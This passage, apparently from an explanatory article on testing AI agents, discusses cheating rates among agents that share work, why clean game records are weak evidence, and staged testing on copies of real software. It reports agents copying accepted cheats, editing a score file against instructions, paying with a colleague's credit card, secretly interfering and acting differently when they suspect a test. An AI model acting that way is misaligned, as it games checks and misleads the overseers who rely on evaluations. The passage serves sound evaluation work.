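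GPT-5.6-luna has a cheating rate of 7% when tested alone, so an evaluator who ran only that test might approve it for a team in which nearly every member would copy an accepted cheat. Agents that will share work therefore need testing together, including with a cheat already in the shared file. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. When reviewers find a cheat, they should check every agent that could have read it, because a random sample may miss a cluster of agents that copied it. Removing the cheat from the shared file also seems sensible, although Vaid didn't test this.

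### From good conduct in a game to real software

A clean record in a game is weak evidence that an agent will behave well on real software. One reason is statistical. Suppose an agent plays 300 games without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful actions were 1% per game, it would still produce such a record about one time in 20:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

The result therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, or almost 100 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. That limit applies only to the same game under the same conditions. The cheating rates described earlier changed with the type of task, the harness and what the agent's teammates had done.

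Games also lack many of the situations that test an agent's judgement. A Minecraft agent can do well for weeks without finding a stranger's password or receiving a vague request to delete files. The game may reward actions that would be harmful elsewhere, such as taking everything from an unlocked chest.

An agent's behavior can also depend on whether it believes its environment is real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. An agent might therefore behave worse in a game than on software it believes to be real, so bad conduct in a game doesn't prove that it would behave badly elsewhere. But an agent can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Mythos 5 apparently did so once during training, when it decided to pay with a colleague's credit card because it was in a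 sandbox "anyway". Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

The opposite error can occur if an agent behaves better because it recognizes a test. In 12 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test changed its behaviour.

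An agent's bad conduct in a game is more informative than its good conduct. If an agent edits the score file after being told not to, a builder has a specific reason to test whether it will also change files it shouldn't during real work. Games are also useful for testing the harness, because a fault that leaves a character walking after the stop control is used could also leave a script deleting records.

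Testing an agent on a copy of the real software, with invented customers and the same tools, permissions and approval gates, gives the best evidence of how it will do real work. The shop could give its agent 200 fake records, some with blank dates, and see whether it reports the blanks before asking to delete anything. It could then give the agent read-only access to the real records, and later let it delete only records on a list that a person has approved.
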